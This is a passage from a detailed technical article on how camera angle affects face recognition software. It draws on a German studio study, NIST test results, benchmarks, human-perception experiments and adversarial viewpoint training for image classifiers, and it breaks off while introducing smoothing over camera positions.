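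Schulz and colleagues, from Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), built a photo studio with even lighting and a plain background. The central camera photographs the face from the front. Eight more surround it at 15 degrees, four of them on the diagonals, and another four stand 45 degrees to the left, right, above and below. Between June 2022 and February 2025, the team collected 2,476 usable recordings of people with a neutral expression and no glasses.

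One test measured the effect of viewpoint by comparing each angled image only with the frontal image from the same recording. The person hasn't aged or changed their hair between the two images, and the shadows on the face stay the same because the head stays still and the cameras are in different places.

They used a threshold of 0.755 for a commercial matcher whose scores run from 0 to 1. They had first tested this setting on frontal images, with 41,600 mated pairs and about 6.1 million non-mated ones. It rejected no mated pair and produced 24 false matches, all of them between identical twins. The angled images gave these results:

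| Camera position | Mean score | Scores below 0.755 | No embedding | Total rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° to one side | 0.995 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 15° to the other side | 0.995 | 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 15° above | 0.995 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 15° below | 0.995 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 45° to one side | 0.978 | 0 | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 45° to the other side | 0.976 | 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% |
| 45° above | 0.939 | 23 | 6.38% | 7.31% |
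| 45° below | 0.891 | 138 | 11.55% | 17.12% |

Moving the camera by 15 degrees lowered the score only slightly, less than recording the person again on another day did. Pairs of frontal images of one person from different recordings had a mean score of 0.989, and the mean at 45 degrees to the side was only about 0.01 lower.

Moving the camera up or down by 45 degrees hurt recognition far more. This fits the earlier point that the symmetry of a face helps with yaw but hardly with pitch. Recognition was also much worse from below than from above, for reasons that are less clear. Photographs from below may be rarer in the training data, but Schulz and colleagues didn't test this, and developers of commercial matchers don't usually publish their training sets.

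### Most of the rejected faces had no score

The total in the last column combines failures to acquire with low scores:

$$\text{rejected} = \text{FTA} + (1-\text{FTA})\cdot\text{FNMR}$$

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) for the camera 45 degrees below was 11.55%, or about 286 images. Of the remaining 2,190 or so, 138 scored below the threshold, which is a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 6.3%. The same calculation gives an FNMR of 1.0% for the camera above.

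Failures to acquire made up about two thirds of the rejections of images taken from below, seven eighths of those from above, and all but one of those from the sides. A better embedding network wouldn't have prevented these failures.

The cameras' very high resolution may have contributed to the failures. Schulz and colleagues noticed that it sometimes interferes with face detection, and that shrinking the images can help. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because this matcher processed every frontal image from the same studio, but it might make faces at difficult angles even harder to process.

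The sideways result is limited to one commercial algorithm. The team also ran four other matchers, including ArcFace, but reported only their frontal results. The participants were cooperative and mostly young, with an average age of about 31, and many were students or staff of the university. They came back for repeated recordings, about five each on average, so the 138 low scores may come from far fewer people whose faces the algorithm matches poorly from below.

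Comparing images from one recording also makes matching easier than it is in practice. A border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph that may be years old, so the score is already lower before the camera angle reduces it further. Schulz and colleagues found that the false match and false non-match rates for frontal images were equal at a threshold of about 0.92, which they considered too strict for real use. At that threshold, even the average score from 45 degrees below would count as a non-match.

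The angle test contains no pairs of different people, so it can't show whether strangers look more alike to the software when the camera moves. More recently, a slide in *Face Recognition*, a talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026), reports that the false non-match rate and the false match rate both rise with yaw angle. The pattern that Cao and colleagues found in a 2018 network is therefore not limited to older software.

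### NIST's test at 45 degrees and more

The German study measures the effect of viewpoint alone on one matcher. NIST's public test of one-to-one matching covers hundreds of matchers, but its photographs differ in more than viewpoint. In February 2023, NIST added a category to the test that compares border photographs with portraits taken at a yaw of at least 45 degrees.

Two sources describe the category slightly differently. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* says the visa portrait is the photograph with the large yaw. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the test, says the yaw of the two photographs differs by 45 degrees or more. If the border photograph is roughly frontal, the two descriptions cover nearly the same pairs.

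Neurotechnology took the following error rates from NIST's results on October 19, 2026, when the table listed one algorithm for each of 451 developers. The median is the middle value among developers with a result in that category.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
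| Visa and border, yaw of 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The fairest comparison is between the two visa rows, which have the same FMR. For every 100,000 mated pairs, a large yaw raises the best result from 140 misses to 240 and the median from 780 to 3,850. This is a modest increase for the best products but a serious problem for the typical one. The lowest figures in the two rows may belong to different companies, though. The miss rate of Neurotechnology's algorithm rose from 0.19% to 0.96%, about the same fivefold increase as the median.

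Yaw may not cause the whole increase. Visa applicants normally face the camera, so a portrait at 45 degrees is unusual and may well be worse in other ways, such as lighting or sharpness. The rest of the table shows that such flaws matter, because the median matcher missed more pairs when comparing two ordinary border photographs than in the category with large yaw. Border staff take their photographs in a hurry with webcams, sometimes against bright backgrounds.

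Kiosk photographs gave the worst results. Neurotechnology notes that many of them show the face pitched considerably downward, which fits the German finding that pitch does more harm than yaw. But some also cut off part of the face or have other people in the background, so the kiosk results support that finding only weakly.

An algorithm that ranks well on frontal photos may rank lower on faces turned to the side. Biometric Update reports that in one update of NIST's results, a new algorithm from ROC ranked fourth on mugshots but 14th in the large-yaw category. An algorithm from Entrust, by contrast, ranked about equally badly in both visa categories, at 178th and 181st. Buyers who need a matcher for cameras that capture faces from the side can check the large-yaw results separately.

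The best result has improved little since the category began. Neurotechnology's record of the March 2023 results gives a lowest FNMR of 0.31%, compared with 0.24% now. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST’s new high-angle dataset* reported a winning FNMR of "0.0025 percent" for June 2023. Taken literally, this would be one miss in 40,000, about a hundred times better than today's best result.

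The figure is almost certainly a proportion that somebody mistook for a percentage. The article also turns NIST's default FMR of 0.000001 into "0.000001 percent". Read as a proportion, 0.0025 is 0.25%, which fits neatly between the figures for March 2023 and October 2026. Biometric Update's *Japan’s tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks* gives the score of a sixth-placed algorithm in the same category correctly, as 0.0043 with no percent sign. (It gets the angle wrong instead, describing the category as a yaw of "up to" 45 degrees.)

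### A profile among twelve million portraits

Grother also tested himself informally. He put his 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people, then searched it with other photographs of himself. With algorithms from about 2023, a photograph at 50 degrees of yaw and another at 60 returned his portrait in first place with a high score. When he repeated the test with ten algorithms in 2026, so did a full profile at 90 degrees and a photograph at 55 degrees of pitch.

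This is strong evidence that a frontal portrait and a profile can have enough in common to match. But the test involved one man and photographs that he selected, and some of them still failed. One didn't bring up his portrait among the first 50 results, and another brought it up with only one algorithm, in 15th place.

Ranking the right person first in a search is also a different task from using a match threshold to reject a lookalike who is trying to impersonate them. A face in profile is most likely to be confused with other profiles, and a database of mostly frontal portraits contains few of those.

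Grother's advice for everyday use is much more cautious. He describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which people can expect face recognition to work, and limits it to 5 degrees of yaw and pitch and 8 degrees of roll. The German matcher had no low scores at 15 degrees, so these limits leave a wide margin for at least one good product. A margin makes sense when the photograph may also be blurred, badly lit or ten years old.

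### The public benchmark for profiles

NIST keeps its photographs secret, so researchers who want to test frontal against profile views need a public collection. Since 2016 a common choice has been Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP), which has 7,000 images of 500 people. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, CFP-FP. It uses 3,500 pairs of images of the same person and 3,500 of different people, divided into ten parts. The result is the average share of pairs that the matcher classifies correctly.

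Accuracy on CFP-FP, like accuracy in the selfie test, is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. With 3,500 non-mated pairs, an FMR of one in 1,000 depends on three or four pairs, and an FMR of one in a million is far too low to measure. An accuracy of 99% would mean 70 errors among 7,000 pairs, but the figure doesn't show how many were missed matches and how many were false matches.

The benchmark also doesn't test a series of angles. It can show that one matcher is more accurate on profiles than another, but not whether a match would have failed at 40 degrees or only at 80.

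### Changing a face in small steps

The results from the German cameras have a similar gap. They show that this matcher works at 15 degrees of pitch and often fails at 45, but not where between those angles the problems begin. Finding that point requires a test that changes the view in small steps.

Psychologists have long studied human perception by changing a picture or a sound in small, controlled steps and recording the step at which people stop recognising it, a method called psychophysics. Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) adapted it to face matchers in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*.

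The researchers first removed everyone the matcher already got wrong. In biometrics, these people are called goats if they are hard to match, lambs if they are easy to impersonate, and wolves if they are good at impersonating others. Removing them left only the sheep, who match themselves and nobody else, so any later error must have come from the change to the picture.

Next, the software applies a change $T$ of strength $\delta$ to each remaining image $x_i$ and compares the result with the originals. For a matcher that uses cosine scores and a threshold $t$, the match rate is

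$$\alpha(\delta) = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i)\cdot f(T_\delta(x_i)) \ge t\,\}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $\#$ counts those who still match their own original. Plotting $\alpha$ against $\delta$ gives a curve that starts at 1 and falls as the change gets stronger. If $T$ is a turn of the camera, $1-\alpha(\delta)$ is the share of faces whose verdict flips at that angle, in just the sense in which this article defined a flip at the start.

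Richard Webster and colleagues added blur, noise, bars and contrast changes to face photographs, in 200 steps each, and used 3D face software to vary expression in 50 steps, but they didn't turn the faces. They did rotate objects in their earlier work on object recognition. There they first found the view that a network recognised best and then rotated the object away from it, so that performance could only get worse. A test that starts from two identical face images doesn't need this search, because their score is already as high as it can be.

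The face experiments show that high accuracy on standard photographs does not guarantee that a network will tolerate gradual changes. FaceNet and OpenFace were independent attempts to rebuild the same Google system. On a standard collection of photographs, FaceNet had an accuracy of 99.2% and OpenFace 92.9%. Under gradual changes, however, FaceNet usually failed well before the other networks, including OpenFace. Closing the eyes of a rendered face, as in a blink, sharply reduced the match rate for both FaceNet and OpenFace but did not affect another network, VGG-Face.

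When Richard Webster and colleagues looked for a reason, they found that FaceNet's developers had left out difficult training images, such as partly covered faces and silhouettes. They consider this the most likely cause, though the networks also differed in design and in the software that aligned the faces. The same thing could happen with viewpoint, since a detector that discards side views from a training set removes examples the network would need.

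The method has two weaknesses that would also affect a test of viewpoint. It sets a high threshold, as long as the original images cause no errors, so matches may fail sooner than they would in a working system. The match rate also measures only how often images of the same person still match, so the curve wouldn't show whether turning the heads made strangers match each other.

### When the rendering causes the error

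A computer can rotate a 3D head model one degree at a time, which a studio full of cameras can't do. But errors in the rendered images may affect the matcher's results.

Head shape is the most obvious source of mistakes, because software working from a single photograph has to guess it. Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) tested how much the guess matters in *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*. For 1,000 artificial people and 1,000 real ones, they wrapped the surface appearance of each person's face around three different 3D head shapes. They then rendered each head from the front and at three yaw angles, up to 90 degrees for the artificial people and 75 for the real ones.

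A neural network then compared pairs of renderings in which both heads were turned to the same yaw angle. When the heads had the same texture but different shapes, performance dropped rapidly as they turned away from the front. The viewpoint was the same within each pair, so the difference in shape must have caused the drop.

This happens because a wrong guess about depth doesn't show in a frontal picture but becomes more visible as the head turns. In the earlier example of two noses that look identical from the front, the tips are 2.5 mm apart in the picture at 30 degrees of yaw and 4.3 mm apart at 60 degrees.

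When a test renders a face at different yaw angles, the error from a badly guessed head shape grows with the angle. A plot of scores against rendered yaw therefore mixes the effect of viewpoint with the effect of a slightly different head, and the error can't be removed by measuring it once at zero degrees and subtracting it. Rendering the face without turning it is still a sensible check because it reveals damage to skin texture or lighting, but it can't reveal a nose of the wrong length.

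The size of the error depends on the software. Banerjee and colleagues compared two rendering methods and found a much steeper drop with the one that kept each 3D shape intact. The other method adjusts the jawline, which makes the heads more alike. The drop was also steeper for artificial Asian faces than for white ones, perhaps because the collection contained fewer Asian head shapes, so the three the software picked were less similar to each other.

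Choosing the head shape more carefully didn't help much. Banerjee and colleagues used 68 landmarks and the look of the skin to score how well each shape fitted a face, then compared good fits with poor ones from people of the same sex and ethnic group. Average similarity between the renderings and the original texture was between 0.57 and 0.63 for both, and the poor fits did slightly better in two of the four groups. That isn't surprising if the fit comes from a frontal picture, which contains little information about depth.

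Hill and colleagues rotated laser scans of real heads, so they could render a profile without guessing the shape of the nose. Experiments with wholly artificial people, such as those by Choithwani and colleagues, also avoid guessing, because an invented head has no true shape to get wrong. However, a matcher may not treat invented people like real ones.

### Artificial faces that rank matchers backwards

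Borsukiewicz and colleagues put that to the test for whole collections of artificial faces. They ran 24 matchers on 12 artificial collections and seven real ones, CFP-FP included, and checked whether the artificial faces put the matchers in the same order as the real faces did. Their measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of matchers and $d_i$ is the difference between a matcher's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and exactly reversed ones −1.

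The MorphFace and Vec2Face collections averaged 0.87 across four error measures. With 24 matchers, this corresponds to a typical difference of three or four places in the ranking, and rankings from real collections also differ somewhat from each other. Both collections were designed for training matchers rather than testing them.

The collections made specifically for testing ranked matchers differently from real photographs. The ranking on Syn-Multi-PIE, whose thresholds proved far too strict for real photographs in Apila's border study, had an average correlation of 0.03 with the real rankings, so it was practically unrelated to them. ControlFace10k averaged −0.52, which means matchers that did well on real faces tended to do badly on it.

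ControlFace10k fails as a test of viewpoint because its artificial people resemble one another too much, so pairs of strangers get high similarity scores. It otherwise looks ideal, with 3,336 people each shown once from the front, once in left profile and once in right profile. In Syn-Multi-PIE, some mated pairs (two images of the same person) are so different that no reasonable matcher could connect them, while others are too similar to be a challenge.

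A network's embeddings of both collections also differ from its embeddings of real photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of embeddings and is 0 if these are the same. The distance from CFP-FP was between 29 and 73 for the other real collections they compared, 37 for MorphFace, 122 for Syn-Multi-PIE and 230 for ControlFace10k. But a small distance wasn't enough to make a good test. Another collection, CemiFace, was closer to the real photographs than MorphFace was but ranked the matchers less accurately.

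Some experiments with rendered heads are still useful despite these results. Kortylewski and colleagues compared networks that differed only in the viewing angles in their training images, and a flaw shared by all the images is less likely to distort that kind of comparison. Using artificial profiles to choose between two products for a border agency is riskier, as is assuming that real faces stop matching at the same yaw as rendered ones.

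Even MorphFace and Vec2Face have only been shown to rank matchers correctly. A collection can rank 24 matchers in the right order and still make a 45-degree turn look twice as harmful as it is. Researchers could check for this against the German recordings by rendering the same participants from the 13 camera positions, running the same matcher, and seeing whether about 1% of the faces fail from the side and 17% from below.

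## How people see tilted photographs and turned heads

If you tilt a photograph of a friend, you see at once that it's still the same photograph, so a matcher that answers "different people" looks broken. That answer is indeed wrong under the ISO/IEC definitions, because both images show one person. But people who call the matcher broken also assume that the right answer is easy to find. Experiments on human vision can test that assumption if they separate recognising a picture from recognising a person.

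### The frame turns and the face gets thinner

Lord Kitchener, the minister on a famous British recruiting poster of 1914, seems to look at you wherever you stand. In *Facing the Spectator* (2016), Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues used his portrait to measure what people see when a picture slants. They showed it on a computer screen, framed on a brick wall that either faced the viewer or was turned 40 degrees to the left or right. They analysed the settings of 131 people without special training, 7 art students and 20 vision researchers.

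To show how slanted the wall looked, each person tilted an ellipse until it seemed to be a circle painted on the bricks. They also moved the pupils of a cartoon face until its gaze matched Kitchener's, and changed the face's width and height until its proportions matched his.

People saw the wall turn but underestimated how far. The median setting in the untrained group was 33 degrees, when the geometry called for 50. The gaze hardly appeared to move: when the wall was slanted, it appeared to point about 5 degrees away from the viewer on average, in the direction opposite to the wall's turn.

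The face looked thinner to all three groups. A flat picture slanted by 40 degrees appears 77% as wide as it does from the front, and people typically made the cartoon face even narrower than that. If they had mentally corrected for the slant, they would have given the face nearly the same proportions as in the frontal view. Koenderink and colleagues conclude that people correct the shape of the frame for the slant, but not the shape of the face inside it.

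Short clips of a framed portrait swinging 40 degrees to either side gave a similar result. The untrained group said the frame turned in 95.4% of their answers and that it kept its shape in 82.8%. They most often said the face turned with the frame and also changed shape. When the frame moved but the face stayed frontal, most people saw the face neither turn nor change shape, so the frame's movement alone can't explain the effect.

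In all these tests, the slant was only drawn on a flat screen. A real tilted photograph gives your two eyes extra clues to its slant, which might also help you correct for the distortion of the face.

### Small slants go unnoticed

Researchers have long disputed whether people correct for the slant of a picture when they look at it. In *Picture perception*, Rosinski, Mulholland and colleagues (1980) reported evidence from two experiments that they do. They suggested that people compare their actual viewing position with the one they assume to be right for the picture.

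*Compensation is unnecessary for the perception of faces in slanted pictures* (Busey, Brady and Cutting, 1990) offers a simpler explanation: people don't notice the distortion when the slant is small. The researchers computed how face photographs would look at a slant and printed the results on ordinary sheets, so the sheets gave no clue to the slant. Students rated the distortion from 1 to 7, and no student saw the same face twice. Pictures with no slant and pictures slanted 22 degrees sideways both scored about 2.45, while those slanted 44 degrees scored 6.2.

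The high score at 44 degrees means little, because the instructions gave a picture at that slant as an example of a 7. The equal scores at 0 and 22 degrees are more informative. A slant of 22 degrees narrows a face by only 7%, and without the original for comparison, the face could pass for that of a slightly thinner person. In another experiment, viewers who saw the whole set noticed a small difference at 22 degrees. They also found pictures tilted as if seen from above or below more distorted than pictures slanted sideways.

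Busey and colleagues then drew frames around the faces. If people used the frame to correct the face, a frame with the same slant should have made the face look more normal, but it made no reliable difference. Liu and Ward (2006), in *Face recognition in pictures is affected by perspective transformation*, also tested correction by placing viewers where the picture's perspective is geometrically right. This hardly changed how strongly perspective affected recognition of unfamiliar faces.

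The evidence suggests that people tolerate the distortion of a face in a slanted photograph rather than correct for it. The face looks thinner, but they can still recognise it. The edges of the paper probably help them see that it is the same picture turned at an angle, but face recognition software crops those edges out before its network computes an embedding.

### How far a face can stretch

A slanted photograph seen from a distance looks squeezed in one direction, so experiments with stretched faces show how much of this distortion people tolerate. In *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, Sandford, Burton and White (2013) asked people whether they knew the person in a picture. One experiment used faces stretched vertically or horizontally, and another added sheared and twisted faces, seen from the front and from a three-quarter view. Accuracy held up in every condition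 for both familiar and unfamiliar faces, but the distortions affected how long people took to answer correctly.

The experiment shows that stretching a photograph doesn't stop people from recognizing a face they know or make a stranger seem familiar. It doesn't show whether people can match a stretched photograph of a stranger to a normal one, because they could correctly answer "unfamiliar" without matching the face to anything.

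Gilad-Gutnick, Harmatz and colleagues (2018) tested the most extreme distortions, with 40 people, in *Recognizing facial slivers*. According to Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces*, squeezing celebrity faces by as much as 80% had almost no effect on how accurately people recognised them. A flat photograph would have to slant by about 78 degrees to look that narrow. The researchers think this tolerance evolved because people need to recognise faces from different viewpoints.

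Turning a head squeezes its picture and also moves the nose relative to the eyes, and people don't tolerate every such change. In *Facing distortion*, Cui and Bex (2025) warped faces so that neighbouring parts shifted by different amounts. Eight people then picked which of four warped faces showed the same stranger as a normal photograph. They made more mistakes as the shifts grew, and did worst with warps that repeated about four to eight times across the face. Cui and Bex link this scale to the distance between the eyes.

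People tolerate a uniform squeeze, whereas Strehle and colleagues found that two networks were sensitive to facial layout. But the networks processed different edits from the ones people saw, so the two results don't show at what slant a matcher would fail on a photograph that people still recognise.

### Recognising a picture or a person

Favelle and Palmisano (2012), in *The Face Inversion Effect Following Pitch and Yaw Rotations*, showed 20 students a frontal face for a quarter of a second, then a second face that was either frontal or turned. The students decided whether both faces belonged to the same person. They did best when the second face was also frontal. They did worse when it was turned 15 degrees to the side, but not reliably worse at 45 or 75 degrees than at 15.

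The experiment used one photograph per person and viewpoint, so when both faces were frontal and showed the same man, the students saw the same picture twice. They could succeed by recognising the picture rather than the person. This was not possible at 15 degrees, which may explain why the first small turn reduced performance so much and larger turns reduced it little further. However, with 20 students, the experiment could have missed a modest further decline. With pitch, performance did fall further as the angle increased.

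Estudillo and Bindemann (2014), in *Generalization across view in face memory and face matching*, used two photographs of each person, taken with different cameras, even when both were frontal. Forty students studied 40 strangers' faces from the front and later had to pick them out from among new ones. They recognised 66% of the studied faces in a new frontal photograph, but only 37% in profile.

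That is below the 50% expected from guessing, because participants had become more inclined to call any profile "new". They also correctly called more of the new faces "new". A face matcher behaves similarly if a change of viewpoint lowers all its scores but its threshold stays the same.

When the same students compared two photographs side by side, the difficulty mostly disappeared. They averaged above 87% accuracy when comparing a front view with a profile. They were less accurate than when comparing two front views, by 3 percentage points for pairs of the same person and 10 points for pairs of different people. About one in six scored 95% or more on the mixed views. In a second experiment, people matched faces across views just as well when they could see only the inner part of the face, so hairstyles can't explain the result.

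This is good evidence that a front view and a profile usually share enough information to show whether they belong to the same person. If a matcher rejects two such views of the same person, and the photographs are as clear as these, it has probably missed some of that information. Expecting a perfect score would be less fair, since most of the students didn't get one either.

### Friends and strangers

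The person in the tilted photograph at the start was a friend, which makes recognising them much easier. People can recognise familiar faces despite marked distortion, more so than unfamiliar ones, as Chauhan, Kotlewska and colleagues (2020) note in *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*. When software blended several faces into one, people picked out friends and family more reliably than other faces, according to the Max Planck Society's *How little information our brain needs to recognize a face* (2025). Noyes and Jenkins found the same advantage for familiar faces in photographs taken from different distances.

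You have seen a friend's face from many sides and in many moods. A matcher with one passport photograph on file is more like a person comparing two strangers, even if its network has learned from millions of other faces. People's ability to recognize celebrities in squeezed photographs is therefore too high a standard for the matcher, and it is fairer to measure it against students comparing strangers side by side.

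### People and a network on the same pairs

Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, gave 87 students and a face recognition network the same pairs of photographs, cropped to the inner face. One photograph in each pair showed a face from the front, and the other showed a face from the front, with the head turned 45 degrees, or in full profile. Each pair showed the same person twice, identical twins, or two unrelated people of the same sex and race and similar age.

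Students rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The researchers used these ratings to compute the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Photographs compared | Students, unrelated people | Students, identical twins |
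|---|---|---|
| Two front views | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Front view and 45° | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Front view and profile | 0.869 | 0.652 |

The students still did well on profiles of unrelated people, but with twins, their advantage over guessing was about half as large at 45 degrees as with two front views. Twins presumably differ so little that even a moderate turn can hide the differences. But Parde and colleagues tested a different group of 29 students at each angle. They ran the frontal group first and didn't assign students to groups at random, so some of the decline could come from differences between the groups.

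The network separated same-person pairs from unrelated people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, and reached 0.96 with twins. Its accuracy also fell as the viewpoints moved further apart, so these two figures can't both hold at every angle. It matched or beat nearly all the students across the conditions. Trained forensic examiners would probably have done better than the students, but Parde and colleagues didn't test any.

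A perfect AUC doesn't rule out a flip, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Every same-person pair may score higher than every pair of strangers, yet some same-person pairs can still fall below a threshold set on other photographs. With twins, a network can make the opposite error, ranking the pairs correctly but still calling them matches. In a NIST test that Parde and colleagues describe, no algorithm could detect a twin posing as the other at a threshold that lets through one stranger in 10,000.

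The researchers correlated the network's scores with the students' average ratings, separately for each kind of pair and each angle, to see whether the network had trouble with the same pairs as people. The two were reliably related in six of the nine cases, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. Pairs that looked alike to people therefore often scored high with the network too, but the agreement was far from complete. Scores and ratings were not reliably related for front views and profiles of the same person, where a low score could become a false non-match, but with only 40 pairs of each kind, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

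### Which networks judge similarity as people do

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) examined what a network has to learn for its judgements to resemble human ones. They trained six networks of the same design on different tasks and compared them with the judgements of 864 people. A third of the participants judged pairs of artificial faces whose viewpoints differed by 45 degrees of yaw. These participants arranged six pairs at a time from "same person" to most dissimilar, and the researchers checked how closely each network's order agreed with the participants' order.

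The clearest results came from pairs that the researchers had designed to make the networks disagree. On these pairs, two networks matched people's judgments most closely. One had learned inverse rendering, which means working out the 3D shape, skin, pose and lighting that produced a picture. The other was an autoencoder, which had learned to compress real photographs and rebuild them. Both did better than the two networks trained to identify faces, the task closest to face matching.

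The results aren't enough to conclude that people recognise turned heads by building a 3D model in their minds, or that matchers should do the same. The inverse-rendering network had trained on the same type of artificial face that appeared in the test, which may have given it an advantage. On more realistic artificial faces, where the researchers didn't control the pose, a network trained to identify people in real photographs matched human judgement best. No network's judgements matched people's as closely as people's judgements matched one another's.

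The test also left out the judgement that matters most for a flip, which is how much less alike a turn can make two photographs look before people stop accepting them as the same person. All six pairs in a group had the same two viewpoints, so people only had to rank faces across a 45-degree turn.

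## Searching for viewpoints that break a model, and proving there are none

The German studio test left gaps between its camera angles, which more cameras would narrow but never close. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) point out in *TSS* that no grid of tests can cover every value of an angle that varies continuously.

Claims about robustness to viewpoint therefore differ in strength:

- Average accuracy is the share of right answers over many viewpoints, usually picked at random.
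- A worst-case search looks for a viewpoint at which the model fails. If it finds one, anybody can check the failure. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed.
- Certified robustness is a proof that the answer stays the same at every viewpoint within a stated range.

A model can do well on average even if, for most of the pictures it gets right, there is a slightly different viewpoint at which it fails. Nearly all the research on this uses image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "chair" or "table", rather than face matchers.

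### Failing viewpoints close to correct ones

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ruled out the possibility that networks fail at odd viewpoints simply because their training photographs rarely include them. (The paper first appeared as *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*.) They rendered their own training set from 440 3D models of objects in 11 categories, all given the same plain surface, with 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting for each model. The camera positions covered all directions evenly, so no viewpoint was rare.

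Their search program starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It makes small random changes to the camera settings, renders the results, and keeps the settings that most reduce the network's confidence in the right category. The next round starts from those settings, and the search continues until the network misclassifies a picture or the program reaches its maximum number of rounds.

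For ResNet18, a common network design, the search found a nearby failure for 71% of the correctly classified pictures. On average, the camera settings had changed by only 1.83% of their full range. For a vision transformer, a newer design, it found nearby failures for 85% of the pictures. Two networks designed to ignore sideways shifts of the picture did better, at 45% and 53%. When the search could change only the lighting, it found nearby failures for 42% of ResNet18's pictures.

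In four examples whose coordinates appear in the first version of the paper, the camera moved about 1 to 12 degrees around the object and also pointed at a slightly different spot.

The study shows that training on evenly spread viewpoints isn't enough to prevent failures, but the networks it tested weren't very accurate. On new renderings of the same objects, ResNet18 was right 75% of the time and the vision transformer 58%, so there was usually a failing viewpoint nearby. Their errors also had no clear pattern across camera positions, whereas face matchers fail mostly at steep angles. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how often a good face matcher has a failing viewpoint nearby.

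Later networks are still fragile in this way. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that the predictions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large general-purpose image networks, can change when a picture shifts by a single pixel. Alignment largely protects a face matcher from shifts, but not from a change of viewpoint.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

If a search can find failing viewpoints, developers can add them to the training data. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, did this with a method they call VIAT. It has two parts that work against each other:

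$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(h_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is object $i$ rendered from viewpoint $v$, $y_i$ is its correct category, $h_W$ is the classifier with weights $W$, and $L$ is its error. The inner part searches for a distribution of viewpoints $p_i$ that makes the error large, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce it. The term $H$ favors varied viewpoints, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without $H$, the search could settle on one bad viewpoint, and the classifier would learn to handle only that one.

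In practice, the training runs like this:

1. For each object, the software learns a neural radiance field, a 3D representation that it can render from any viewpoint, from pictures taken from many sides.
2. The search describes a viewpoint by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. It draws 100 viewpoints at a time, checks where the classifier does worst, and shifts its next draws towards those places. It can follow up to 15 bad regions per object at once.
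3. The software renders the object from some of the bad viewpoints and mixes these pictures with ordinary photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32. The classifier trains on the mixture.
4. The search then resumes against the improved classifier. To save time, it updates only one randomly chosen object per category in each of the later rounds.

Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 artificial objects in 100 categories and kept one object in ten for testing. The table gives the percentage of pictures that two networks classified correctly after different kinds of training.

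| Extra training pictures | ResNet-50, ordinary photos | ResNet-50, bad viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary photos | ViT-B/16, bad viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
| Common viewpoints | 85.76 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 46.48 |
| Random viewpoints | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
| Bad viewpoints (VIAT) | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

Training on random viewpoints already helped a lot, and searching for bad ones raised accuracy by another 26 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. ResNet-50 still got about 40% of the bad viewpoints wrong after this training.

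The gains on real pictures were much smaller. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, ResNet-50 improved from 35.92% to 37.39%. On real videos of five kinds of object, the improvement ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. These collections may contain few of the worst viewpoints, or what a network learns from rendered objects may carry over only partly to real ones.

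The same idea worked less well for Madan and colleagues. On an artificial sorting task with 100-dimensional data, they added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training points, and the search still found a failure near every point. They think the number of examples needed grows too fast with the number of dimensions. The VIAT results are more encouraging, probably because it takes only six numbers to describe a viewpoint and objects in the same category tend to have similar bad viewpoints. But neither study guarantees anything about viewpoints that the search missed.

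A guarantee matters more when someone is trying to cause an error, and researchers have shown that deliberately changing the geometry of a face image can mislead a matcher.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Taking a vote across many viewpoints can guarantee that a small camera movement won't change the answer. Software renders the object from random viewpoints around the given one, runs the network on each image, and returns the most common answer. If the camera moves slightly, the new range of viewpoints largely overlaps the old one, so the vote changes only slightly and an answer with a clear lead remains the most common.

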